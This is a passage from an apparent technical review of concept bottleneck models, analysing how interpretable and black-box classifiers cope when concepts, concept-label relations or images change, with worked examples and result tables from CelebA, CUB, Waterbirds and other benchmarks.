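At test time, c₁ and c₂ are zero for everyone, so every face takes the same path and gets the answer "no". The split on c₃ is on a branch that no face reaches, so the tree never uses the one concept still available. Since all faces get the same score, the AUC is exactly 50%. The tree cannot contain a split on c₄ or c₅ because each has only one value in the training data and so does not separate any examples.

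A tree that split on c₃ first would keep some of its accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues report that in the actual test, the decision tree's rules contained only one concept on average. If that concept was c₁ or c₂, zero-padding would make the tree's output constant. If it was c₃ and c₃ kept its column, the change of concepts would not have affected the tree.

Less readable models have the same problem. In XGBoost, the trees that split only on c₁ or c₂ now contribute the same amount for every face. XGBoost's default branches for missing values would not help, because a zero counts as an ordinary value here. Even if the team had marked c₁ as missing, the training data had no missing values from which XGBoost could learn which branch to use.

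In a neural network such as ReluNet, the new concepts can even do harm. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its input. Because c₄ and c₅ are always zero during training, their weights stay at their random starting values, unless the training method gradually shrinks all weights. When c₄ is present at test time, it adds its more or less random weights to the network's calculation.

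### Did each concept keep its own column?

The examples so far assume that each concept keeps its own column. The team could also have packed the test concepts into the three columns that the training concepts had used. The formula would then become

z = −2 + 3c₃ + 2c₄ + c₅.

A face with only c₃ would get a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.27, because c₃ would now have c₁'s weight. The model would no longer predict "no" for everyone, but its predictions would make sense only as far as each new concept happened to correlate with the one it replaced.

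The paper does not specify which arrangement the team used. Nor does the documentation of their software library, *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga, Marra and colleagues, 2020), which includes only the three artificial datasets. The use of zeros suggests separate columns, because both sets contain three concepts and packing them would have given every model the right number of inputs without padding.

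The result for logistic regression, however, fits packed columns better. Suppose the label is the eight-digit number, the attributes are evenly split and independent of each other, and the truth degrees are perfect. For a class whose members all have c₃, a model that uses only c₃ ranks each member above the half of the other faces that lack it and level with the half that have it, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 75%. The same holds for classes whose members all lack c₃, if the model has learned a negative weight for it. With three usable concepts, seven eighths of the other faces differ in at least one of them, which gives 7/8 + 1/16 = 94%.

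| Concepts that the predictor uses | Expected AUC |
|---|---|
| c₁, c₂ and c₃, as in training | 94% |
| Only c₃, in its own column | 75% |
| c₃, c₄ and c₅, packed into the old columns | 50% |
| c₃, c₄ and c₅, after retraining | 94% |

The packed arrangement gives 50% on average because the misplaced weights point in the right direction for some classes and the wrong direction for others. Correlations between the attributes could raise or lower this figure.

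With separate columns, logistic regression should therefore have scored well above chance. Mistakes in the truth degrees would lower the expected AUC below 75%, but not to chance. If the encoder ranked a face with c₃ above a face without it in 90% of pairs, the expected AUC would still be 70%. Either the team packed the columns, or the label or some other detail differed from the 2022 setting. The tree's result fits both packed and separate columns, since a tree that splits on c₁ or c₂ alone drops to chance even with separate columns.

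The column layout affects how significant the failure is. With separate columns, the failure shows what happens when a model loses two of its three inputs. With packed columns, it results from entering one concept's values under another concept's name, a mistake that a careful user would avoid.

### Are the zeros to blame?

Zero is a poor choice for a missing truth degree, because it means that the concept is definitely absent. A common alternative is the training average. If c₁ and c₂ are each present in half of the training faces, the formula becomes

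z = −2 + 3·0.5 + 2·0.5 + c₃ = 0.5 + c₃,

and the two possible probabilities become 0.62 and 0.82. The model now predicts "yes" for everyone instead of "no". The ranking has not changed, so neither has the AUC. For logistic regression with separate columns, the zeros determine which wrong answer the model gives, but the loss of ranking comes from the missing values themselves.

Handling missing values better would help the tree. When c₁ is unknown, a program can follow both branches and average the answers, weighted by how often each branch occurred in training. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are unrelated and the final split predicts "yes" if c₃ is present and "no" otherwise. The score is then 0.5 + 0.25·c₃, so faces with and without c₃ get different scores again.

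A still better method is to estimate the old concepts from the new ones. Suppose that c₁ is present in 80% of faces with c₄ and 20% of faces without it, and that c₂ has the same relation to c₅. For a face with c₄, the estimate for c₁ is 0.8 instead of 0. The old formula then gives the following probabilities:

| Concepts present at test time | Estimated c₁ | Estimated c₂ | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
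| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| c₅ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| c₄ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| c₃, c₄ and c₅ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

The predictions vary with the new concepts even though the weights have not changed. A person can follow the steps: c₄ makes c₁ likely, and c₁ counts in favor of "yes". This method needs some images with values for both the old and the new concepts, but no new task labels. CelebA provides such images because it has labels for all 40 attributes of every face.

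### Do truth degrees lack the correlation?

Barbiero and colleagues think DCR succeeds because embeddings contain more information than truth degrees about how the training and test concepts correlate. DCR's rule networks depend only on embeddings, so they can use this information when the concepts change.

But truth degrees can also reveal the correlations, because anyone who has them for all five concepts across a set of faces can calculate how often c₁ and c₄ occur together. The training data the team set up for the interpretable baselines lacked this information. The column for c₄, if there was one, contained only zeros, so it could not correlate with any other column.

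The paper also gives no figures for the correlations. It describes the five concepts as highly correlated because they are all attributes of faces, but two attributes of faces can be unrelated. If the correlations were weak, estimating old concepts from new ones would not have helped much.

The claim is true in the more limited sense that embeddings can carry more information about an individual image than any correlation between truth degrees could provide. In the example above, guessing c₁ from the truth degree of c₄ is right 80% of the time. But the embedding of c₄ is a vector computed from the whole photograph, so it may contain the actual value of c₁ for that face.

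### What the embeddings already contained

This extra information may have little to do with correlations between concepts. The test concepts came from the attributes of the 2022 task, so although c₄ and c₅ were new to the label predictors, the encoder had most likely trained on labels for them as well as on the final label.

Training on the final label encourages the encoder to put any information that helps predict the class into any of the embeddings, including information about the seventh and eighth attributes, which are part of the label but not among the concepts. The embedding of c₄ could therefore contain c₁, c₂ or even the whole label. If so, DCR was using information about the label that the encoder had already extracted from the photograph, and did not need to learn how the facial attributes relate to one another.

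The baselines' truth degrees came from the same encoder, but one number per concept can carry much less additional information. The label predictors being compared therefore have very different amounts of information about each photograph.

DCR's label predictor can accept new concepts without retraining, but the model as a whole cannot. Suppose a clinic starts to record a sign that was not part of the original training. A concept embedding model has separate layers for each concept, so it cannot produce an embedding for the new sign until someone adds and trains new layers. In the code examples in *PyTorch, Explain!*, the programmer has to specify the number of concepts when creating the encoder, but only the embedding size and the number of classes when creating DCR's rule layer.

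### Can the rule networks use unfamiliar embeddings?

Networks trained on the embeddings of c₁, c₂ and c₃ may be unable to use the embedding of c₄, even if it contains the right information. Each concept's embedding comes from its own layers, so the fifth number in one embedding can represent something different from the fifth number in another. The training loss does not directly require related concepts to have similar embeddings.

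Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the same scoring function for all concepts, so the embeddings of different concepts should indicate presence in a similar way. DCR might therefore detect from the embedding that c₄ is present. To produce a correct rule, it also has to determine whether c₄ counts for or against a class, which depends on which concept c₄ is.

Suppose a class consists of smiling faces without makeup, and "lipstick" replaces "makeup" at test time. The rule should then include "not lipstick". The role network will produce this only if the embedding of "lipstick" resembles that of "makeup" more than that of "smiling" in the respects that affect the network's output.

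Other experiments leave it unclear whether this works. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recovered missing bird concepts from embeddings, but they trained new classifiers to do so, whereas DCR got no further training. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, the embeddings contained information about the shape of unfamiliar feet, but probes trained on familiar feet often failed to recover it.

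DCR may also have relied mainly on c₃, which was available in both training and testing and had a familiar embedding. Like the decision tree's rules, DCR's contained only one concept on average. If that concept was usually c₃, DCR could have ignored the new concepts. By the estimate above, the truth degree of c₃ alone allows an AUC of up to about 75%, roughly the most that DCR seems to have scored. The embedding of c₃ could contain enough extra information to allow a higher score.

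The baselines trained on embeddings could help answer this question. If each concept kept its own columns, these models received the 16 numbers for c₃, zeros in place of c₁ and c₂, and new values for c₄ and c₅ that they had not learned to use. A high score would show that the embedding of c₃ is enough, without transferring knowledge to new concepts. A low score would be better evidence for DCR's shared networks, unless the team had packed the columns instead of keeping them fixed for each concept.

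### The missing controls

DCR differs from logistic regression on truth degrees in two ways. It uses embeddings, and it applies the same networks to every concept instead of learning separate weights for each. The team tested three of the four possible combinations:

| | Truth degrees only | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each concept | Tree, logistic regression, XGBoost, ReluNet | The same four models |
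| Shared networks for all concepts | Not tested | DCR |

A simple model for the empty cell would apply the same small network to each truth degree and add up the results, so it could accept c₄ and c₅ without padding. It could do little more than count the concepts present, because a truth degree of 0.9 is the same input whichever concept it belongs to. If it still performed almost as well as DCR, most of DCR's advantage would come from its ability to accept a changed list of concepts. If it stayed near chance, the embeddings would be the more likely cause of that advantage.

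Two further controls would give the interpretable models a fairer chance. One is to estimate c₁ and c₂ from the test concepts, as in the example above. This requires labels that the encoder has most likely already trained on, so it would not give the baseline an unfair advantage. The other is to retrain logistic regression on c₃, c₄ and c₅. With only three inputs, this takes little compute, but it requires task labels for some images with the new concepts. A high score after retraining would show that the new truth degrees contain enough information and that the original failure came from using an outdated predictor.

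To find out why DCR succeeded, the team could have tested it on c₃ alone. A similar score would mean that c₄ and c₅ contributed little. The 2022 task has six concepts, so the team could also have tested DCR on c₄, c₅ and c₆, which would leave no shared concept. A third test could use embeddings from an encoder trained on the concept labels but not on the final label. If DCR's score then dropped sharply, label information in the embeddings would explain its success better than correlations between the concepts would.

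AUC also doesn't measure how often DCR predicted the right class, since it can be high when the correct class usually ranks well but not first. Even with unchanged concepts, the concept embedding model in the 2022 experiments identified the exact CelebA class only 30.6% of the time. Its dataset contained about 16,900 photographs, a fifth of them for testing, so each class had an average of only 13 test photographs.

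### What the result means for other models

Every model with a fixed list of inputs has this problem, whether or not the model is interpretable. Suppose two functions give the same output whenever c₄ and c₅ are zero but differ when either is present. Both fit the training data equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Using a larger neural network or more trees would not solve this. The final layer of a concept embedding model has the same limitation, because it has separate weights for each concept's embedding.

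A black box that predicts the label directly from the photograph would not be affected, because it does not depend on a fixed list of named concepts and the photographs in this test did not change. Barbiero and colleagues did not test such a network. All their black boxes received concepts as inputs, so the result is not evidence that concept-based models cope better with change than black boxes in general. Changes to the photographs themselves are a separate problem, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

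The result also does not show that readability makes a model fragile. Logistic regression with estimated values for the missing concepts would be just as readable and might do much better, while XGBoost and ReluNet have the same fixed inputs despite being harder to read. DCR's practical advantage is that its label predictor accepts a new list of concepts without retraining, which is useful when no task labels are available.

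Because the formula is readable, a user can see before running any test that the two concepts with the largest weights are missing from the test data and that the new ones have no weight. By contrast, DCR would produce a rule containing c₄ in the same form as any other rule, whether or not there was a good reason for the networks to include it.

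## Models that accept new concepts or adapt to new relations

In the CelebA test, logistic regression had no weight for concepts that were missing from its training data. Some later models compute one from the meaning of the concept's name, while others refit their weights with new or stored data. When the concepts stay the same but predict the label differently, their weights must change.

Removing a concept is the simplest case. For a linear label predictor, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that training without a concept gives the same result as training with its value fixed at zero. Barbiero and colleagues also filled missing concepts with zeros, but only at test time, so the other weights were not adjusted to the change. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) avoids full retraining by using influence functions, which estimate how removing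 or adding a concept or some of the training data would change the trained weights.

### Rebuilding a classifier from concept names

In *Explain via Any Concept*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) introduced OpenCBM, which lets users choose the concepts after training. The team trained an ordinary image network to classify birds while pulling each image's vector toward the average CLIP vector for that bird's species. This makes the network's vectors comparable with the vectors CLIP's text encoder produces for phrases such as "yellow belly".

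The trained classifier has a vector v for each class and computes the class score as h(x)·v, where h(x) is the image vector. If the user's concepts have the text vectors t₁ to tₖ, OpenCBM finds the weights α that minimize

‖v − Σᵢ αᵢtᵢ‖².

Each weight then multiplies its concept's score, h(x)·tᵢ. Suppose the vector for "banana" is (3, −1) and the text vector for "yellow" is (1, 0). The best weight for "yellow" is 3, which leaves a residual of (0, −1). If the user adds "round", whose text vector is (0.6, 0.8), weights of 3.75 for "yellow" and −1.25 for "round" reproduce the classifier exactly. "Round" gets a sensible negative weight without any new images, although the weight for "yellow" also changes.

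If the concepts do not reproduce the classifier, OpenCBM can add the residual's contribution to the class score. This restores the original accuracy but makes the residual a side channel. On CUB, the full model scored 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary network of the same type. Tan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from random samples of a list of about 10,000 concepts. Accuracy was 44.1% with 5% of the list, 80.3% with 10% and 82.9% with 20%.

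The size of the residual shows how much of the classifier the concepts fail to reproduce, and users can check it before they use the model. But a small residual does not show that the concepts are relevant. The CLIP vectors in this experiment have 1,024 numbers, and any 1,024 linearly independent text vectors can reproduce any classifier, whatever the phrases mean. The high accuracy with about 1,000 concepts may therefore be due as much to their number as to their content. When the team searched for concepts to fill the residual for one species, the yellow-breasted chat, the early results included "melodious song", which a photograph cannot show.

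OpenCBM also only redescribes what the network has already learned. A newly discovered sign of melanoma would get a useful weight only if the existing classifier already relied on the visual information behind it.

### Generating weights from a concept's meaning

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (FCBM; Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weights. The hypernetwork takes the CLIP text vector of one concept and outputs a weight for every class. It processes each concept separately, as DCR's rule networks do, so it accepts any number of concepts. The text vector for "yellow" is the same for every image, unlike DCR's concept embeddings, so the weights for "yellow" are also the same and a person can list them in advance.

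A selection step called sparsemax then removes most of the concepts. For each class, it subtracts a threshold from all the weights and sets any negative results to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the remaining weights add up to τ, a number that the model learns. For weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is 0.3 and the new weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With τ = 0.1, only the first concept remains. In the main experiments, about 28 concepts per class kept a nonzero weight. No concept can have a negative weight like that of "round" in the banana formula.

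To test the model on new concepts, the team replaced its entire concept set with concepts from two newer language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The results were obtained without fine-tuning, using a large CLIP image network. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of places.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original concepts | 97.2 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 51.4 | 80.6 |
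| New concepts, DeepSeek-V3 | 94.9 | 62.3 | 23.1 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| New concepts, GPT-4o | 94.2 | 59.7 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 50.6 |

All of these results are far above chance, so the hypernetwork had learned something general about how a concept's meaning relates to the classes. But the model lost more than half its accuracy on birds, and Du and colleagues advise caution with such fine-grained categories. Some of the loss may come from the replacement concepts. After the replacement, the model misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, because the DeepSeek-V3 list did not contain "blue".

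Du and colleagues report that the model "generalizes well" after one epoch of fine-tuning, a single pass through the labeled training images. They show the resulting accuracies only in a bar chart, without giving the numbers. If they kept their usual batch size of 50,000 images, that epoch updated the weights only once on CUB and both CIFAR datasets. To the extent that accuracy recovered, the earlier drop came from the generated weights, not the new concepts.

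A language model can also use a concept's meaning directly, without numerical weights. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary bottleneck model to detect concepts and shortlist possible classes, then a language model to choose among them. In one example, the language model mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet, but corrected its answer when a user mentioned a forward-arching feather on the head, which was not in the concept list. Chat-CBM's accuracy on CUB was 81.5%, compared with 75.2% for the bottleneck model alone. However, there are no weights to check in advance, and a new concept cannot help if the correct species is not on the shortlist.

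Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, retrieve concepts for each image from a bank of millions and select among them with sparse linear regression. The method needs no training on the task, but the relevant concepts aren't known until the image arrives.

### Learning new concepts after the old images are gone

New concepts sometimes arrive with new classes. For example, a model might learn about ducks first and encounter the concept "webbed feet" only when geese are added, after its owner has deleted the duck photographs for privacy or storage reasons. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents RetroCBM, which can still learn from the deleted photographs because it keeps certain averages.

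For each photograph, a fixed image network produces features z, and a CLIP-like model produces an image vector u. The CLIP-like model's score for a concept is e·u, where e is the concept's text vector. RetroCBM fits a linear predictor of this score from z with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. The solution is

w = (S_zz + λI)⁻¹ S_zu e,

where S_zz is the average of zzᵀ, S_zu is the average of zuᵀ, λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Neither average depends on the concept, so RetroCBM can compute both before anyone has named it.

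For example, two duck photographs might have a single feature each, one with z = 1 and u = (0.6, 0.8) and the other with z = 2 and u = (0.8, 0.6). The average of z times u is then (1.1, 1.0). If the concept "webbed feet" is added later with the text vector (0, 1), its scores on the photographs are 0.8 and 0.6, and the average of z times the score is 1.0. The dot product of the stored average and the text vector gives the same 1.0 without the photographs.

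These statistics, together with the average features of each class, also give the exact squared classification error of any set of weights on all the images so far. RetroCBM can therefore refit the weights for ducks to include "webbed feet". In tests on three datasets, the results matched those from keeping all the images, apart from rounding errors.

After each phase, Ji and colleagues measured accuracy on all classes seen so far, then averaged it over the phases. The table shows results for ten phases. CI-CBM also discards old images but represents old classes with artificial features, while MuCIL keeps 500 old examples.

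| Average accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Aircraft | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCIL | 47.9 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| CI-CBM | 68.9 | 69.0 | 29.5 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| RetroCBM | 73.6 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 39.8 |

RetroCBM was the most accurate in all 16 combinations of dataset and number of phases, although the comparison did not include black-box models. Letting old classes use concepts introduced later raised accuracy on those classes by 7.4 points on CUB and 6.6 points on Aircraft, a set of airplane photographs.

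The evidence that the new concepts mean what their names suggest is weaker. Ji and colleagues compared the predictions for newly named color concepts with human labels among birds of the same species. The ROC AUC was 53.2%, up from 49.0% without the statistics from old images, but still close to chance. The predictor barely distinguished birds with a color from others of their species without it. Its scores may therefore largely reflect the species.

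The stored averages are useful only while both networks stay the same, because a new CLIP-like model would produce different vectors. The averages also preserve the old relation between images and labels, so if the criteria for a diagnosis changed, statistics from earlier patients would bias the model toward the outdated criteria.

### Keeping the concepts and updating their relation to the label

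*Tree of Concepts* addresses changing relations in tables of patient data. It trains a shallow decision tree on early data and freezes it. Each leaf becomes a concept, defined by the conditions on the path to it, such as "over 60 and low blood pressure". A neural network learns to predict the leaf from the patient's data and outputs a probability for each leaf. A linear label predictor turns these probabilities into a diagnosis. When new data arrive, the network and the label predictor train on them and on a sample of old patient records (replay).

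The experiments divided the data by age or by year of admission and trained the models on one group after another. The table gives average performance on earlier groups, then performance on the current group. All the models used replay. FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data.

| Earlier / current groups | Decision tree | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | Tree of Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
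| Heart disease (ROC AUC) | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Diabetes (F1) | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Intensive care, by year (ROC AUC) | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| Intensive care, by age (ROC AUC) | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

Tree of Concepts has a large advantage over plain trees, but its lead over XGBoost is in most cases about as large as the standard errors. That lead also depends on replaying old records. Without replay, Tree of Concepts scored only 0.57 on earlier intensive-care groups in the test by year, against 0.72 for XGBoost, also without replay. The groups differ in their mix of patients and possibly in how signs relate to outcomes, so the results do not isolate concept-label shift.

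The leaf rules may not fully explain the predictions. The heart disease data include 180 training patients, and each leaf must contain at least 50, so the tree can have at most three leaves. A head that received only the correct leaf could give at most three different scores. The model matches XGBoost on this task, which suggests that the leaf probabilities leak additional information about the patient. However, the paper reports that performance changes little when the tree's own leaf replaces the predicted one.

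The network's most likely leaf matched the tree's leaf for 81% to 91% of patients, with the lowest agreement on the intensive-care data. In up to about a fifth of cases, the explanation would therefore include a rule that the patient does not satisfy. Clinicians have not yet evaluated the explanations.

### Checking the weights before use

| Model | What a person can read | What needs refitting | Can a person check a new concept's weight? |
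|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCBM | A weight for each concept and class, but not the residual | The weights, without images | Yes, and the size of the residual |
| FCBM | The selected concepts and their weights | Nothing in the hypernetwork at first; one epoch with labeled images to improve accuracy | Yes |
| RetroCBM | A weight for each concept and class | The concept predictors and weights, from stored averages and new labeled images | Yes, after refitting |
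| Tree of Concepts | The leaf rules and their weights | The network and head, with new and old patient records | It accepts no new concepts, but the updated weights are readable |

Reading the weights can expose an implausible relation, such as "round" counting in favor of "banana", but not a mistake in detecting the concept. In RetroCBM, the late-arriving concept "yellow crown" counts toward the prothonotary warbler and against the hooded warbler. These weights helped the model identify a prothonotary warbler correctly. But the model gave a hooded warbler an even higher score for "yellow crown", so the same weights favored the wrong species.

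High accuracy after a change of concepts is not a sufficient check either. Tapli and colleagues obtained high accuracy with random strings, using linear concept scores followed by linear weights, the same design as OpenCBM and RetroCBM. They got a similar result with terms from Roman law.

Tapli and colleagues propose testing a concept set before training. For each image, they standardize the similarity scores between the image and the concepts, convert them into probabilities p that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. With four concepts, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. A low average entropy across images means only a few concepts stand out in each image, which they treat as a sign of a suitable set. A second version first averages the similarity scores within each class to test whether the concepts are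 relevant to the labels. Both versions could flag a list of random strings, but neither can show whether a particular concept's weight is correct.

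## Accuracy against black-box models when the images change

Concept bottlenecks could plausibly do better than black boxes when the photographs change but the concepts and labels stay the same. A gull has white wings on a beach and in a parking lot, so a model that identifies birds by their wings should depend less on the scenery. But the concept encoder is a neural network that works from the same pixels as a black box, so it can learn the same misleading cues, and noise can disrupt it in the same way.

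### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

The hopeful evidence comes from Koh and colleagues, who built the TravelingBirds dataset from CUB by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a scene from the Places dataset. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen type of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test images, they reshuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead. A network that had learned to associate sky with robins would misclassify them.

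| Species error (%) | Ordinary CUB | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The standard network was the best of the four on ordinary photographs and the worst on TravelingBirds. Koh and colleagues explain that species share concepts, which weakens the link between concept and background. Each species appears against only one type of scene in training, but at least ten species have each of the 112 concepts, so the encoder trains on "white wings" against at least ten types of scene.

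The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds, and their concept error was about 7%, twice as high as on ordinary CUB. Since all birds of a species have the same concept labels, an encoder could also learn a shortcut, recognizing the scene and outputting the concepts of the species that goes with it.

The comparison leaves out the network that learned concepts and species side by side, which had the lowest error on ordinary CUB. Without it, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from predicting through the concepts and how much simply from training on concept labels. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

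### Bottlenecks and black boxes on the same network

Choi and colleagues made a closer comparison by building every model on the same frozen CLIP-type network. The black boxes were zero-shot classification and a linear probe. Two of the three bottlenecks, the post-hoc and label-free designs, used named concepts. In the third, an algorithm learned the concept vectors that gave the highest accuracy, so these vectors initially had no names.

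The tests included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar defects. In Waterbirds, models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the match between bird and background changes at test time. In MetaShift, the objects that appear together change, for example from beds with cats in training to beds with dogs in the test. Camelyon17 consists of medical images from hospitals with different lighting. The table shows accuracy on the shifted images, averaged over the classes. For the bottlenecks, the second number is accuracy after an adaptation procedure.

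| Accuracy under shift (%) | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Label-free | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
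| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

Before adaptation, the models' ranking depended on the test. Both bottlenecks with named concepts did slightly worse than the linear probe on damaged images and slightly better on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks were less accurate than both black-box models, falling from about 98% or more on the familiar backgrounds to below chance. Zero-shot classification did best on Waterbirds and MetaShift, probably because it was never trained on the misleading photographs.

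The Waterbirds and TravelingBirds tests used different kinds of concepts, which can explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In TravelingBirds, every concept described the bird. The post-hoc bottleneck for Waterbirds had many concepts related to land and water, and Choi and colleagues found none related to birds that could have helped, so the label predictor had to rely on the background.

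These bottlenecks also do not automatically protect against noise, because a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor works like a linear probe. The concepts limit which linear functions the model can learn, but they may not exclude those sensitive to noise.

A readable bottleneck lets a user find and remove a misleading concept, but the model may then have too little information left to classify well. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test of this on MetaShift, where beds appeared next to cats in training and next to dogs in the test. After "cat" was removed, a linear bottleneck recognized none of the beds, while one that added up non-linear functions of the concepts still recognized 82% of them. The linear model's failure on beds was an extreme case, since over six such shifts it averaged five points less than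 the non-linear model's 83.1%.

### Adapting to unlabeled images

Choi and colleagues' adaptation method, CONDA, updates a bottleneck as batches of unlabeled test images arrive. It first gives each image a provisional label from the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident, and then carries out three more steps.

The first step adjusts the concept vectors so that the test images get concept scores similar to those of training images from the same class. This requires the mean and covariance of the training scores for each class, but not the training images. For each test image, CONDA computes the distance D_own between its scores and those typical of its provisional class, and the average distance D_other to the remaining classes. It then minimizes

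ln(D_own / D_other),

with a penalty for moving the concept vectors far from their original positions.

Suppose the only concept is "fur", with an average score of 4 for cats and 1 for trucks and a variance of 1 for both. A blurred cat that scores 3 has squared distances of 1 from the cat average and 4 from the truck average, which gives ln(1/4) ≈ −1.4. If the adjustment raises its score to 3.5, the squared distances become 0.25 and 6.25, and the logarithm falls to ln(0.25/6.25) ≈ −3.2.

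The second step refits the label predictor's weights to the provisional labels while keeping most of the weights small. The third step adds a few new concept vectors, with their own weights, in case the original concepts were incomplete. A penalty makes the new vectors less likely to duplicate the old ones.

The largest gain was almost 29 points, for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds. Adjusting the concept vectors helped most with damaged images, and refitting the weights helped most when the background changed. This fits the distinction between an encoder that predicts the wrong concepts and a label predictor that relies on an outdated relation between concepts and labels. In each case, using only the most helpful step worked about as well as using all three, or better.

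Because the provisional labels come from the black boxes, the adapted models tend to end up with similar accuracy. A bottleneck that was already more accurate can therefore get worse. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the model with learned concepts started well ahead of both black boxes but lost almost five points of accuracy when it trained on their labels.

The adapted explanations are also a mixed success. On Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to count in favor of "waterbird" after adaptation. Choi and colleagues regard this as tailoring the explanation to the new data, and it reflects how the adapted model works. But the model has replaced one background cue with another and could fail again if waterbirds were shown against water. The added concepts were more promising, since an automatic labeling method identified three of the five as feathers, wings and beak.

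### Birds with one changed feature

A model can also predict the label correctly while getting concepts wrong. On CUB, it can get most concepts right by identifying the species and predicting its usual features. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pictures of birds that have one feature changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators often fail to follow such a request and produce an ordinary Blue Jay. The team therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the generator's calculations at each step wherever the two were similar, gradually let the pictures diverge, and discarded the second one. An automatic checker selected the best 50 of 500 pictures for each combination, and people inspected a sample. The final dataset has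 38,400 images, covering 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 features.

The table shows how often each model detected the new feature, how often it correctly reported the old one as absent, and how accurate its concepts were on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Concept accuracy (%) | New feature detected | Old feature reported absent | Ordinary CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, species-level labels | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
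| Joint bottleneck, species-level labels | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Independent bottleneck, per-image labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint bottleneck, per-image labels | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues emphasize that every model detected the new feature less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is harsh, because most concepts are absent from most birds, and a detector that reports a concept only on strong evidence will miss many that are present. The second column is stronger evidence that the models rely on the species. The independent bottleneck with species-level labels was 96.7% accurate on ordinary photographs but reported the old feature in almost half of the altered ones. For the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, the model's output exactly matched the concept list for a normal Blue Jay.

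Species-level labels are a likely cause, but they can't be the whole explanation. They allow the encoder to predict the crown feature from the species without using the crown itself. Training on per-image labels made the models predict the old feature less often, but the models also detected the new feature less often.

Errors in the per-image labels may have contributed. For the 17 concepts the team compared, the per-image labels recorded a feature typical of the species as present only 57.5% of the time. The training photographs also contain few unusual combinations of features. If blue crowns appear mainly on birds with blue wings, a model can fit the training data without learning to tell the two apart, even when the labels are accurate.

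CLIP and similar models did not solve the problem either, despite their much larger training sets. When they had to choose among all the options for a feature, the best model picked the new one 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people.

SUB's results concern the explanation, and a user who checked the predicted concepts to see what was unusual about a bird would often get a description of a normal one. SUB does not compare bottlenecks with black boxes on the final label, and it is unclear which species a Blue Jay with a yellow crown should count as.

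### Noise, blur and dead pixels

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured how image defects affect both the concepts and the label. They applied ten types of corruption, including fog, motion blur, noise and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. The three bottleneck models (label-free, post-hoc and DCBM) all used the same frozen CLIP image network. DCBM gets its concepts from clusters of fragments cut out of the training photographs.

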